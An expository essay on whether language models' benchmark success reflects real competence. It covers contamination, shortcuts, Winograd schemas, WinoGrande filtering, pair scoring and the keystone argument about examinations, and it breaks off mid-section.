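# Testing whether a language model's competence is real: Winograd schemas, examinations, programming contests and arithmetic

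## What would it mean for a language model's competence to be real?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training, and they now pass tests written to detect common sense, professional knowledge or problem-solving skill. Researchers disagree about what passing these tests shows.

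Models' competence is hard to judge partly because their performance is uneven in a way that a person's rarely is. Leading models perform at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that models of the same generation fail some tasks that people find trivial. The top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time across closely related versions of a question. Most of the remaining errors involved images.

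### Prediction, and what comes after it

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

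Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes how a language model is trained. Developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, are random. They run a text through it, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the weights to make the real text more probable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of feeding the model "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training reduces the average penalty over an enormous body of text.

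Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives a reason why learning to predict text could produce something like skill. Internet text records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a network that gets better at predicting it also gets better at modelling what those activities produce. Nearly any task can also be written as text to be continued, with the question first and the answer next.

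A model trained only to predict text is still awkward to use, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Raschka, the initial training on prediction supplies knowledge, the later phases help the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

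How much each phase contributes has changed over time. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of its models since GPT-3.5. The figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from reasoning (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, maintains that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from prediction (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). So a test score reflects predictive competence, meaning skill at predicting text together with the success at tasks that grows out of it, and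 later training does much to produce that success.

It also matters how the model gets to its answer. It can answer at once, using a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed amount of computation, for each token. It can instead write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because each step records a partial result that later steps can use, so a hard question can take more steps than an easy one. Reasoning models are language models whose later training rewards this kind of written reasoning. Finally, the model can hand part of the work to a calculator, or write a program and have a computer run it. A correct product from a calculator shows that the model chose the right calculation, but not whether it could have done the calculation itself.

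### Four explanations of a correct answer

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Most people outside the field care about a benchmark only because they want to know, as Kearns puts it, whether the system can do mathematics. Inferring this ability from a score requires a separate argument for what psychologists call construct validity. That argument must account for at least four ways a model can reach a correct answer.

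**The model remembers the answer.** Language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word (*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, 2026), and that text can include tests. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. Developers seldom disclose that data in full, so *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web as a stand-in, looking for the questions of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. The automatic search tended to miss copies that human searchers found, so the true share may well be higher. Models also tended to score better on the questions that were online.

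A more direct sign comes from MMLU, a large benchmark of examination-style questions. Researchers hid one of the answer options and asked the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing the wording of a wrong answer, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that leading commercial models restored the missing option far more often than would be expected by chance.

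Remembering is not always a defect, though. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. As Nwadike and colleagues note, nobody can derive "appeal to ignorance" from the question without already knowing the term. Memory undermines a result when the test is meant to measure problem solving.

**The model uses a shortcut**, a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues describe a question whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options may choose the soda because it is the only drink. Or it may infer that the missing question is probably about recycling, in which case it has done more or less what the question asks. Both routes lead to the same answer, so the researchers also have models guess the missing question, and they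 count a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guess is wrong.

**The model applies a procedure that works only on familiar cases.** A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In internet text, a shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common than a shift of 12, although both are equally easy to undo. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Similarly, GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. Simple recall of stored answers does not explain this well, since GPT-4 can decode the common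 cipher even for sentences it may never have seen in code.

In the most useful sense, a language model's competence is real if it carries over to new cases, including kinds that were rare or absent in training. This matters because anyone who relies on a model will eventually ask it a question that nobody has asked before. A model can have real competence and still make occasional mistakes.

There is no sharp line between these explanations. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may need to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st, even though that exact problem is new. Memory is not clear-cut either, since models can piece together a memory from many partly overlapping texts, according to the survey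 *Beyond the Black Box* (2026).

Later training can move a model along this scale. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed in o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But on harder cipher messages, it still did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens of written reasoning on the rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was the same.

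In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured how performance changes as positions become less familiar. They used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 reached after each side made ten random legal moves, and 500 with the pieces scattered at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of the random-play positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had fully mastered them should not break them more often in unfamiliar ones.

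With moderate written reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move on the scattered boards fell from roughly 8.5 pawns to 3, on a scale that counts an illegal move as 10. On the common boards it fell to about an eighth of a pawn. Because the proportional gain was smaller on scattered boards than on common ones, the researchers suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory. That seems too strong, since in absolute terms reasoning helped most on the strangest positions. The researchers also grant that scattered positions may be harder in other ways and that they had no human players for comparison.

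### When a result counts as evidence

A test result supports one explanation over another only so far as the two predict it differently. In idealised form, the predictions look like this:

| Explanation | Published question | New question of a common kind | New question of a rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer | Right | Wrong, or a guess | Wrong, or a guess |
| Uses a shortcut | Right, if the cue is there | Right, if the cue is there | Right, if the cue is there |
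| Has a procedure for familiar cases | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Has an ability that carries over | Right | Right | Right |

The middle column is the main concern. A newly written question can rule out a remembered answer without ruling out the other explanations.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model either solves the problems on a published test or remembers the answers, and that each explanation starts out with a probability of 50%. The model would pass with probability 0.9 in either case. A pass therefore leaves the probability that it solves the problems at 50%, however high the score.

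Now give the model a new test. A model that solves would again pass with probability 0.9, but a model that remembers would pass with a probability of only 0.2. The rule for updating (Bayes' theorem) multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability it gave to the result, and then divides by the total:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A pass on the new test raises the probability of "solves" from 50% to about 82%. A fail would have lowered it to about 11%, which is why a test the model might well fail is more informative than one it is bound to pass.

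The result depends on the inputs, and people will disagree about the 0.2. A sceptic may suspect that the "new" questions closely resemble old ones and put the figure at 0.7, in which case the same pass raises "solves" to just 56%. Leaving out an explanation also distorts the result. A third possibility is "has a procedure for familiar cases", which would also predict a pass with probability 0.9 if the new questions are of a common kind. If all three possibilities start at one third, then after the pass "solves" and this new rival are each at 45%. Only questions of an unfamiliar kind could distinguish between them.

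### Two views of prediction, and four kinds of test

Disputes over particular scores stem from a disagreement about whether predicting well amounts to understanding. On one view it does, because a system that could reliably continue whatever a chemist or a lawyer might write would need to understand what they understand. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, goes further, holding that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. He regards the claim that something could pass every test of a quality and still lack it as a matter of faith.

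The opposing view is that a model only imitates understanding, because the thinking was already in the text it was trained on. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) says that language models "echo intelligence back at us". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that human-like output does not by itself establish that human-like mechanisms produced it.

A language model's training objective can't show whether its competence is real, because every answer it gives is a prediction of tokens, whether remembered or reasoned out. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Downes, Forber and Grzankowski, 2024) argues on similar grounds that calling the models "just" predictors underrates them. The evidence has to come from tests, and much of the argument has relied on four kinds: Winograd schemas, examinations, programming contests and arithmetic.

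- Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the change alters what an ambiguous pronoun refers to and common sense is supposed to supply the answer.
- Examinations in fields such as law and medicine ask for professional knowledge and judgement, and their authors had human candidates in mind.
- Programming contests regularly publish new problems and check each solution by running it, so researchers can pick problems that are more recent than a model's training data.
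- Arithmetic offers an endless supply of questions that nobody has written down before, and the mistakes that models make on them can be as informative as the correct answers.

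## Did solving the Winograd schemas show common sense?

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that looked very hard to cheat. In 2019 a language model got 90% of it right, and several of the people who had built the test concluded that passing it did not show common sense. Their reasons were good, but some fit the models of 2019 much better than today's models.

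### Levesque's proposal

The idea for Winograd schemas came from a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to draw on what they know about councils and protests. Levesque's best-known example works the same way: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" refers to the trophy, or to the suitcase if "large" is replaced with "small".

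Levesque offered such pairs as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Human judges are easy to fool, whereas anyone can mark the answer to a question about a pronoun. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions that a pair must meet to count as a Winograd schema:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
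2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Read naturally, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. The basic meanings of the words don't settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. Nor does the frequency with which words occur together. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, since texts often put "racecar" near "fast".
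6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader never notices the ambiguity.

A program would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. If it always picked the noun nearest to the pronoun, it would pick the suitcase whether the sentence ended in "large" or "small". It would be right about one version and wrong about the other, so the random draw would give it a 50% chance of being right. Any other cue that doesn't depend on the changed word would also give it a 50% chance, including cues that nobody has thought of.

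The random draw does not protect against cues that involve the changed word, such as the link between "racecar" and "fast". Only condition 5 guards against them, and someone has to check that it holds.

### Why good schemas are scarce

Levesque and his colleagues expected schemas to be easy to write in large numbers, but Davis, who wrote most of the published ones, could reliably write about three an hour. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers report results on the first 273.

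Promising ideas for schemas often failed because the second sentence of the pair didn't work. Davis and his colleagues liked "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite worthless," where "them" means the books. But the matching version, with "foolish" in place of "worthless", broke condition 5 because "foolish mistake" is a far more common phrase than "foolish book". Readers also have habits with pronouns that override good sense. If one sentence says that Barbara has two sons but Ann has no children, and the next begins "Her children", readers take "her" to mean Ann and get confused.

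Checking a schema was harder still. Condition 5 doesn't specify which texts to count words in. Levesque suggested Google searches, but Google gives different users different results and its index keeps changing. Kocijan and colleagues know of no experiment that tests condition 6, that readers overlook the ambiguity. They also report that in 2018 Trichelair and colleagues, using human annotators, found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to solve because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

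Some researchers also worried about the collection's small size. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that if ten programs guess at random, the best has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Such luck matters when comparing weak programs, but much less when telling a guesser from a person, since people mostly score between 92% and 96%.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Schemas were so scarce that the organisers used 60 ambiguous pronouns from books, newspapers and magazines, without twin sentences, as a qualifying round. The best of the six programs scored 58%, and most of the others contained little knowledge beyond what the published examples required. Nuance, an AI company, had offered $25,000 for a program that came close to human accuracy. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield,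 2023) reports that Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018 with no program near that target.

Progress came from language models. In May 2019, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, reached 72.5% with BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. They hid the pronoun and had BERT compare the probabilities of the two candidate nouns in its place. Then they trained it further on two collections of similar puzzles. One consisted of 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia in which the same noun occurred twice, with the second occurrence hidden. The other was about 1,300 pronoun problems that undergraduates had written on the model of Winograd schemas, with looser standards. For each puzzle, training reduced this penalty:

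penalty = −log P(right noun) + α × max(0, log P(wrong noun) − log P(right noun) + β)

The first part shrinks as the right noun becomes more probable. The second part adds a penalty, weighted by α, until the right noun leads the wrong one by a margin of β. In the Wikipedia phase the researchers set α to 20 and β to 0.2.

BERT scored 61.9% before any extra training, and still 61.9% after training on the Wikipedia sentences alone. Training on the students' problems alone raised its score to 71.4%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from some 1,300 questions in the test's own format, which is far too few to teach a model much about the world. Training on them may have taught BERT to apply knowledge it already had, or just to use patterns specific to the format.

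Another check suggests that the result was fragile. In some schemas the two parties can trade places, so that "Ann asked Mary a question" becomes "Mary asked Ann a question", and the right answer should change to the other party. The model that scored 72.5% changed its answer correctly in only 55% of these cases.

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, November 2019) reported 90.1% accuracy on the Winograd schemas. The result came from RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, after further training on a very large new collection of schema-like questions. The table shows how much the base model and the further training each contributed.

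| System | Extra training on pronoun questions | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 61.9% |
| BERT (May 2019) | 2.4 million from Wikipedia, about 1,300 by students | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | About 1,900 by students | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa (November 2019) | WinoGrande, over 40,000 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | None | 88.3% |
| People, in two studies | None | 92.1% and 96.5% |

The GPT-3 result matters because OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for the task. But its training text contained some of the questions, so the 88.3% may be somewhat inflated.

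### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues built their collection, WinoGrande, because they suspected that high scores came from patterns in the questions. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents per pair of sentences. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article, which kept the topics varied. The sentences had a blank in place of the pronoun. The workers wrote 77,000 sentences, of which 53,000 remained after three other workers checked each one.

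People can spot an association such as "racecar" and "fast", but a network may pick up patterns that nobody notices. So the researchers wrote a filtering algorithm, AFLITE, to find them:

1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Run this model over the remaining 47,000 and record its embedding of each question, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.
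3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on the embeddings of a different random 10,000 questions, to guess whether the answer is option 1 or option 2. A classifier of this kind only computes a weighted sum of the numbers.
4. Have each classifier guess the answers to the questions it did not train on, and give every question a score equal to the share of these guesses that were right.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%.
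6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500.

The filter is based on the idea that a question probably contains a giveaway if a weighted sum can find the answer. In one question it flagged, William is on the beginners' climbing walls and Jason is on the advanced ones because "he" was very weak. A model can match the negative word "weak" to the lesser climber without knowing anything about climbing.

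The filter left 12,282 questions. People got 94% of the test questions right, and RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected. RoBERTa scored at chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, even though 640 unfiltered questions were enough for it to reach 58.6%. A model may need some easy examples to learn the task, or the filtered test may still have contained traces of the patterns that the filter was meant to remove.

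The gap to human performance closed quickly. A later system called UNICORN reached 91.2%, but Kocijan and colleagues deny that this reflected much progress in common sense. Their main objection is that many of the filtered questions are no longer Winograd schemas. Some contain their own answer, such as one in which square tablecloths won't cover round tables because the blank "were square". Others, including one about two men choosing knives for a duel, are barely intelligible.

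The filter also weakened the test, because it judged sentences one at a time and often removed only one half of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions that remained had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. A question without a twin loses the protection of Levesque's design, which ensured that a cue unrelated to the changed word would fail half the time.

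### Counting pairs instead of sentences

Where both twins are available, pair scoring is stricter because it gives a point only if a system gets both sentences right. A random guesser gets 50% of sentences but only 25% of pairs. A system that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both twins, so it gets 50% of sentences and no pairs.

A system that gets 80% of single sentences right may therefore have anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs fully right. Suppose that it answers 100 pairs, or 200 sentences, and makes 40 mistakes. It has 60 pairs fully right if the mistakes fall in 40 different pairs, and 80 if they fall together in 20.

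A model's mistakes could realistically be spread across many pairs, with one sentence wrong in each. Hong and Bennett (2020), in *Tackling Domain-Specific Winograd Schemas with Knowledge-Based Reasoning and Machine Learning*, found that BERT with extra training tended to give similar sentences the same answer. The two sentences in a Winograd pair are nearly identical but have different answers, so giving both the same answer gets one of them wrong. In one of their experiments, the model got 19 of 40 sentences right.

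Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, applied pair scoring to a retrained copy of the RoBERTa model that had reached 90%. They also tested it on two nonsense versions of the sentences. One left out the two nouns, so the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the two nouns. A person can't sensibly answer such questions, so a score clearly above chance suggests that the model used a shortcut or remembered the original sentence.

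| What the model read | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original schemas, nouns left out | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Original schemas, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, nouns left out | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, only the part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% |

In the top row, the model made 28 mistakes in 272 sentences and failed on 28 of the 136 pairs, so each mistake fell in a different pair. In about a fifth of the pairs, the model gave the same answer twice, as if the changed word made no difference. It answered both sentences correctly in the other 108. Giving the same answer twice is a real weakness, but a system that always ignored the changed word would have got no pairs right.

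The 37 associative sentences don't explain the result either. Earlier systems did much better on them than on the rest. A group of language models from 2018, for example, scored 83.8% on those 37 and 60.6% on the others. But leaving them out lowered RoBERTa's score only from 89.7% to 89.5%. The nonsense sentences weaken the case for common sense more, because the model still got 40.4% of pairs right on them, well above chance. It got nearly twice as many right, though, when it could read the whole sentence.

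Elazar and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, mostly from a different experiment. To test what models had learned from ordinary text, before any training on pronoun questions, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair. The model then had to choose, for example, between "large" and "small" for a trophy that doesn't fit. On WinoGrande the best model, ALBERT, got 58.7% of sentences right, and both sentences right in 20.8% of pairs. The researchers describe such results as random and infer that the apparent progress came mainly from training on thousands of similar questions. They add that no training set could supply common sense this way, because there are too many facts, and a model that learns from one question that steel is hard may learn nothing about styrofoam.

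The point about training sets is persuasive, but "random" is too strong. On the original schemas, the same ALBERT model got both sentences right in 57.6% of pairs, and in 54.8% after the researchers removed the associative sentences, compared with 25% for guessing. They discount these figures because the original schemas contain other giveaways. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on WinoGrande, whose sentences they suspect are less natural.

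Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that word association can still earn credit under pair scoring. If "repaired" is associated with the roof and "removed" with the tree, a system can solve both twins from those associations alone. Pair scoring therefore detects systems that ignore the changed word, but it doesn't show whether a system that uses the word also understands the situation.

### Rewording the questions

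Another approach keeps the meaning and changes the words. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) paraphrased WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank came at the end. A similar change would turn Levesque's example into "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because of the size of the ___." Five language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand, corrected 433 and dropped 82 questions that were already faulty before paraphrasing.

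All 18 models tested did worse on the paraphrases. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 74% to 68%. On a sample of 100 sentences from the original Winograd collection, Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66%. Memory of the exact questions can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B fell from 63% to 52% on the WinoGrande questions even though the researchers found none of them in its training data.

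Gevers and colleagues infer that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason. But they changed the scoring along with the wording. For the original questions, they inserted each noun in the blank and measured the probability of the words after it, so both nouns were scored on the same words. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the noun itself, which puts rare or long nouns at a disadvantage whatever the sentence is about. The researchers consider the new scoring the better measure and suggest that it may account for the drop in scores. If so, the drop is weak evidence about whether the models can handle paraphrases. Asking the models both versions as ordinary questions would help separate the effect of the scoring from that of the wording.

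### Did the critics move the goal?

In their 2022 retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They trace the test's failure partly to the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, because people use common sense to do so. They also admit that the schemas covered little ground. Only one deals with what people believe about each other's beliefs, and hardly any touch on practical crafts such as knitting. Systems that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for the choice.

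Others had anticipated this problem. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. At a conference the following year, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would really convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably crack the test given enough resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 72.5% system.

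A defender of the models can reply that this always happens. The designers said in advance that a claim to human-level ability would require a score near 100%, and that even a score reliably above 50% would be significant progress in understanding. Once machines reached those scores, the designers decided that the test had measured something else. If a test stops counting as a test of common sense whenever a machine passes it, no result could ever show that a machine has common sense.

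The complaint is partly justified. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a column from the period, reports that models had reached about 97% on one set of schemas, roughly the human level. It then argues that a machine exposed only to language can't gain the understanding of the world that language requires. Someone who holds that view has no reason to be persuaded by any score on a written test, and it would be clearer to say so before the test.

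But the complaint mostly fails as a reply to Kocijan and colleagues. Hofstadter gave his warning five years before the contest, when no program was close to passing. The faults that researchers found later violated conditions Levesque had set at the start, and the nonsense sentences gave evidence of shortcuts regardless of anyone's opinion of machines. It is reasonable to trust a test less after learning that a model can beat chance on it without reading the relevant half of the sentence.

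Hofstadter was only partly right. He expected engineers to build tricks for this one narrow problem, which describes the systems of 2019 fairly well but not GPT-3. It came close to the best specialised score as a by-product of learning to predict text in general. Kocijan and colleagues note that the criticisms by Elazar and colleagues were aimed at systems with special training and don't apply to the later successes of models without it.

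The retrospective also proposed harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it in the system's own words, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both routinely. Anyone who accepted those proposals in 2022 should count this in the models' favour, even though such work is harder to mark than answers to Winograd schemas.

### Schemas and current models

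The near-random scores from 2021 came from models that are tiny by today's standards. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) gave the WinoGrande test to recent models with only three worked examples each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 94.7%, slightly above the human figure of 94%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with very little room for written reasoning, got 89.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, with its written reasoning switched off, got 83.5%.

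The top score is close to the best a system could expect, because some of the questions are faulty. While translating the 1,767 questions, the researchers found that 89 were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Four open models averaged 56.5% on these, little better than guessing. A system that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the other 89 would score about 97.5%.

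These scores are for single sentences, and comparable pair scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are lacking. But Claude's score sets a rough lower limit on how many pairs it got right. It made about 94 mistakes. If 44% of the test sentences have twins, as in Kocijan and colleagues' count for the filtered collection, there are roughly 390 pairs. Even if every mistake fell in a different pair, Claude would have about three-quarters of the pairs right. The same worst case for GPT-5 is about a quarter, so very little can be inferred about pairs from its score. *Humanity's First Exam* gives more direct evidence, since the leading models did noticeably worse there when they had to get every version of a question right.

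The Estonian translation amounts to a newly worded test, which no model could have memorised before it was written. A translator changed the names, repaired the faulty questions and moved some questions to local settings, so that a cactus in a desert garden became a juniper on an island. Claude scored 93.7%, Gemini 91.1% and GPT-5 82.9%, almost the same as in English, so it is very unlikely that the strongest models simply recall the English wording. The results also cast some doubt on whether these models would show the drop reported in *WinoWhat*, which tested older and weaker ones.

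The translation can't rule out a procedure that works only on familiar cases. Tens of thousands of schema-like questions have been public for years, and the format is no longer unusual for any model trained on the web. One way to avoid the format is to test models on pronouns from real text. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families with older systems that learn from texts in which people have marked what each pronoun refers to. The older systems do relatively badly on Winograd schemas, but they are more accurate than the language models on certain pronouns from real text. In most cases, a combination of the two kinds of system is more accurate still.

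That result is strange if Winograd schemas measure a general ability to work out what pronouns refer to, because the schemas were supposed to be the hard cases. The leading models are stronger than the ones in that comparison and may well have closed the gap. An easy further test would be to try models on the 60 schemas that Davis wrote for the contest in 2015 and had still not published as of 2022.

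## Why do examinations work for people, and does the reasoning carry over to models?

Levesque designed his schemas to catch machines out, but most of the examinations that language models now pass were written to test people. An examination covers a tiny part of its subject, yet a person who does well can usually handle the rest. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) accepts that a good result in the bar exam predicts competence in a lawyer, but denies that the same inference works for an AI system. Whether that is right depends on why the inference works for people.

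### People make the same few mistakes

Physics teachers have good evidence on this from the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics with 30 multiple-choice questions. Many of the wrong options are based on common misconceptions. One question asks about the forces that a large truck and a small car exert on each other, which are equal by Newton's third law. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) reports that 74% of introductory students got this wrong before the course, and 73% of all the students chose the same wrong option, that the larger object exerts the larger force. If their mistakes had been random, each of the four wrong options would have attracted about 18%. Of the instructors, 97% could identify the most common mistake. On another question about the same law, 76% of students were wrong and 61% chose the same wrong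 option, but only 38% of instructors identified it.

The pattern extends across the whole test. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, looked for wrong answers that students tended to give together. Among the 120 possible wrong answers, they found nine such groups in over 4,500 tests taken before the course and eleven in a similar number taken after it. Most of the groups matched a known misconception. An examiner who knows the common misconceptions can write a question to expose each one, so a few dozen questions are enough.

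### The keystone argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal argument. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X includes possible definitions as well as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might have, including all the human misunderstandings. A keystone is then a minimal set of texts S for which the following holds:

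if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who judges every text in the keystone correctly must have understood the concept.

A haiku, as the researchers define it, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. Suppose, for illustration, that people have only two other misunderstandings, and that an examiner asks whether each of two poems is a haiku:

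| Interpretation | Poem about a pond, 5-8-5 | Poem about a traffic jam, 5-7-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 5-7-5 | No | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | Yes | No |
| Any three short lines | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, and about nature | No | No |

Only the correct interpretation gives "no" and then "yes", so the two poems together form a keystone. Neither poem is enough alone, because someone who accepts any three short lines is right about the traffic jam poem, and someone who insists on nature is right about the pond poem.

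Examinations work for people because people misunderstand a subject in only a few ways. There are 2^20 ways, or about a million, to sort 20 poems into haikus and non-haikus. Correct answers about two of the poems still leave 2^18, or 262,144, and only one of those is right about the other 18. An examiner can rule out the rest only because people don't misunderstand haikus in those ways. A machine might judge both poems correctly and still reject every haiku that contains the word "frost", and no examiner would think to check for that.

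Mancoridis and colleagues therefore define a second set, F_l, of the interpretations that language models might have. A keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. It would also be valid if models had no misunderstandings that people lack, or if the keystone happened to expose any such misunderstandings.

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were impressive façades with nothing behind them. Scores can still be meaningful on the researchers' account. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of other questions from the same source. But nobody could infer from this that it will do well at anything other than exam questions.

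### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether models have potemkin understanding, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote a definition of each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

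- **Classifying.** The model says whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from competitions held after the models' training cutoffs, games written by economics doctoral students, and 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- **Generating.** The model writes an example that also meets other conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
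- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

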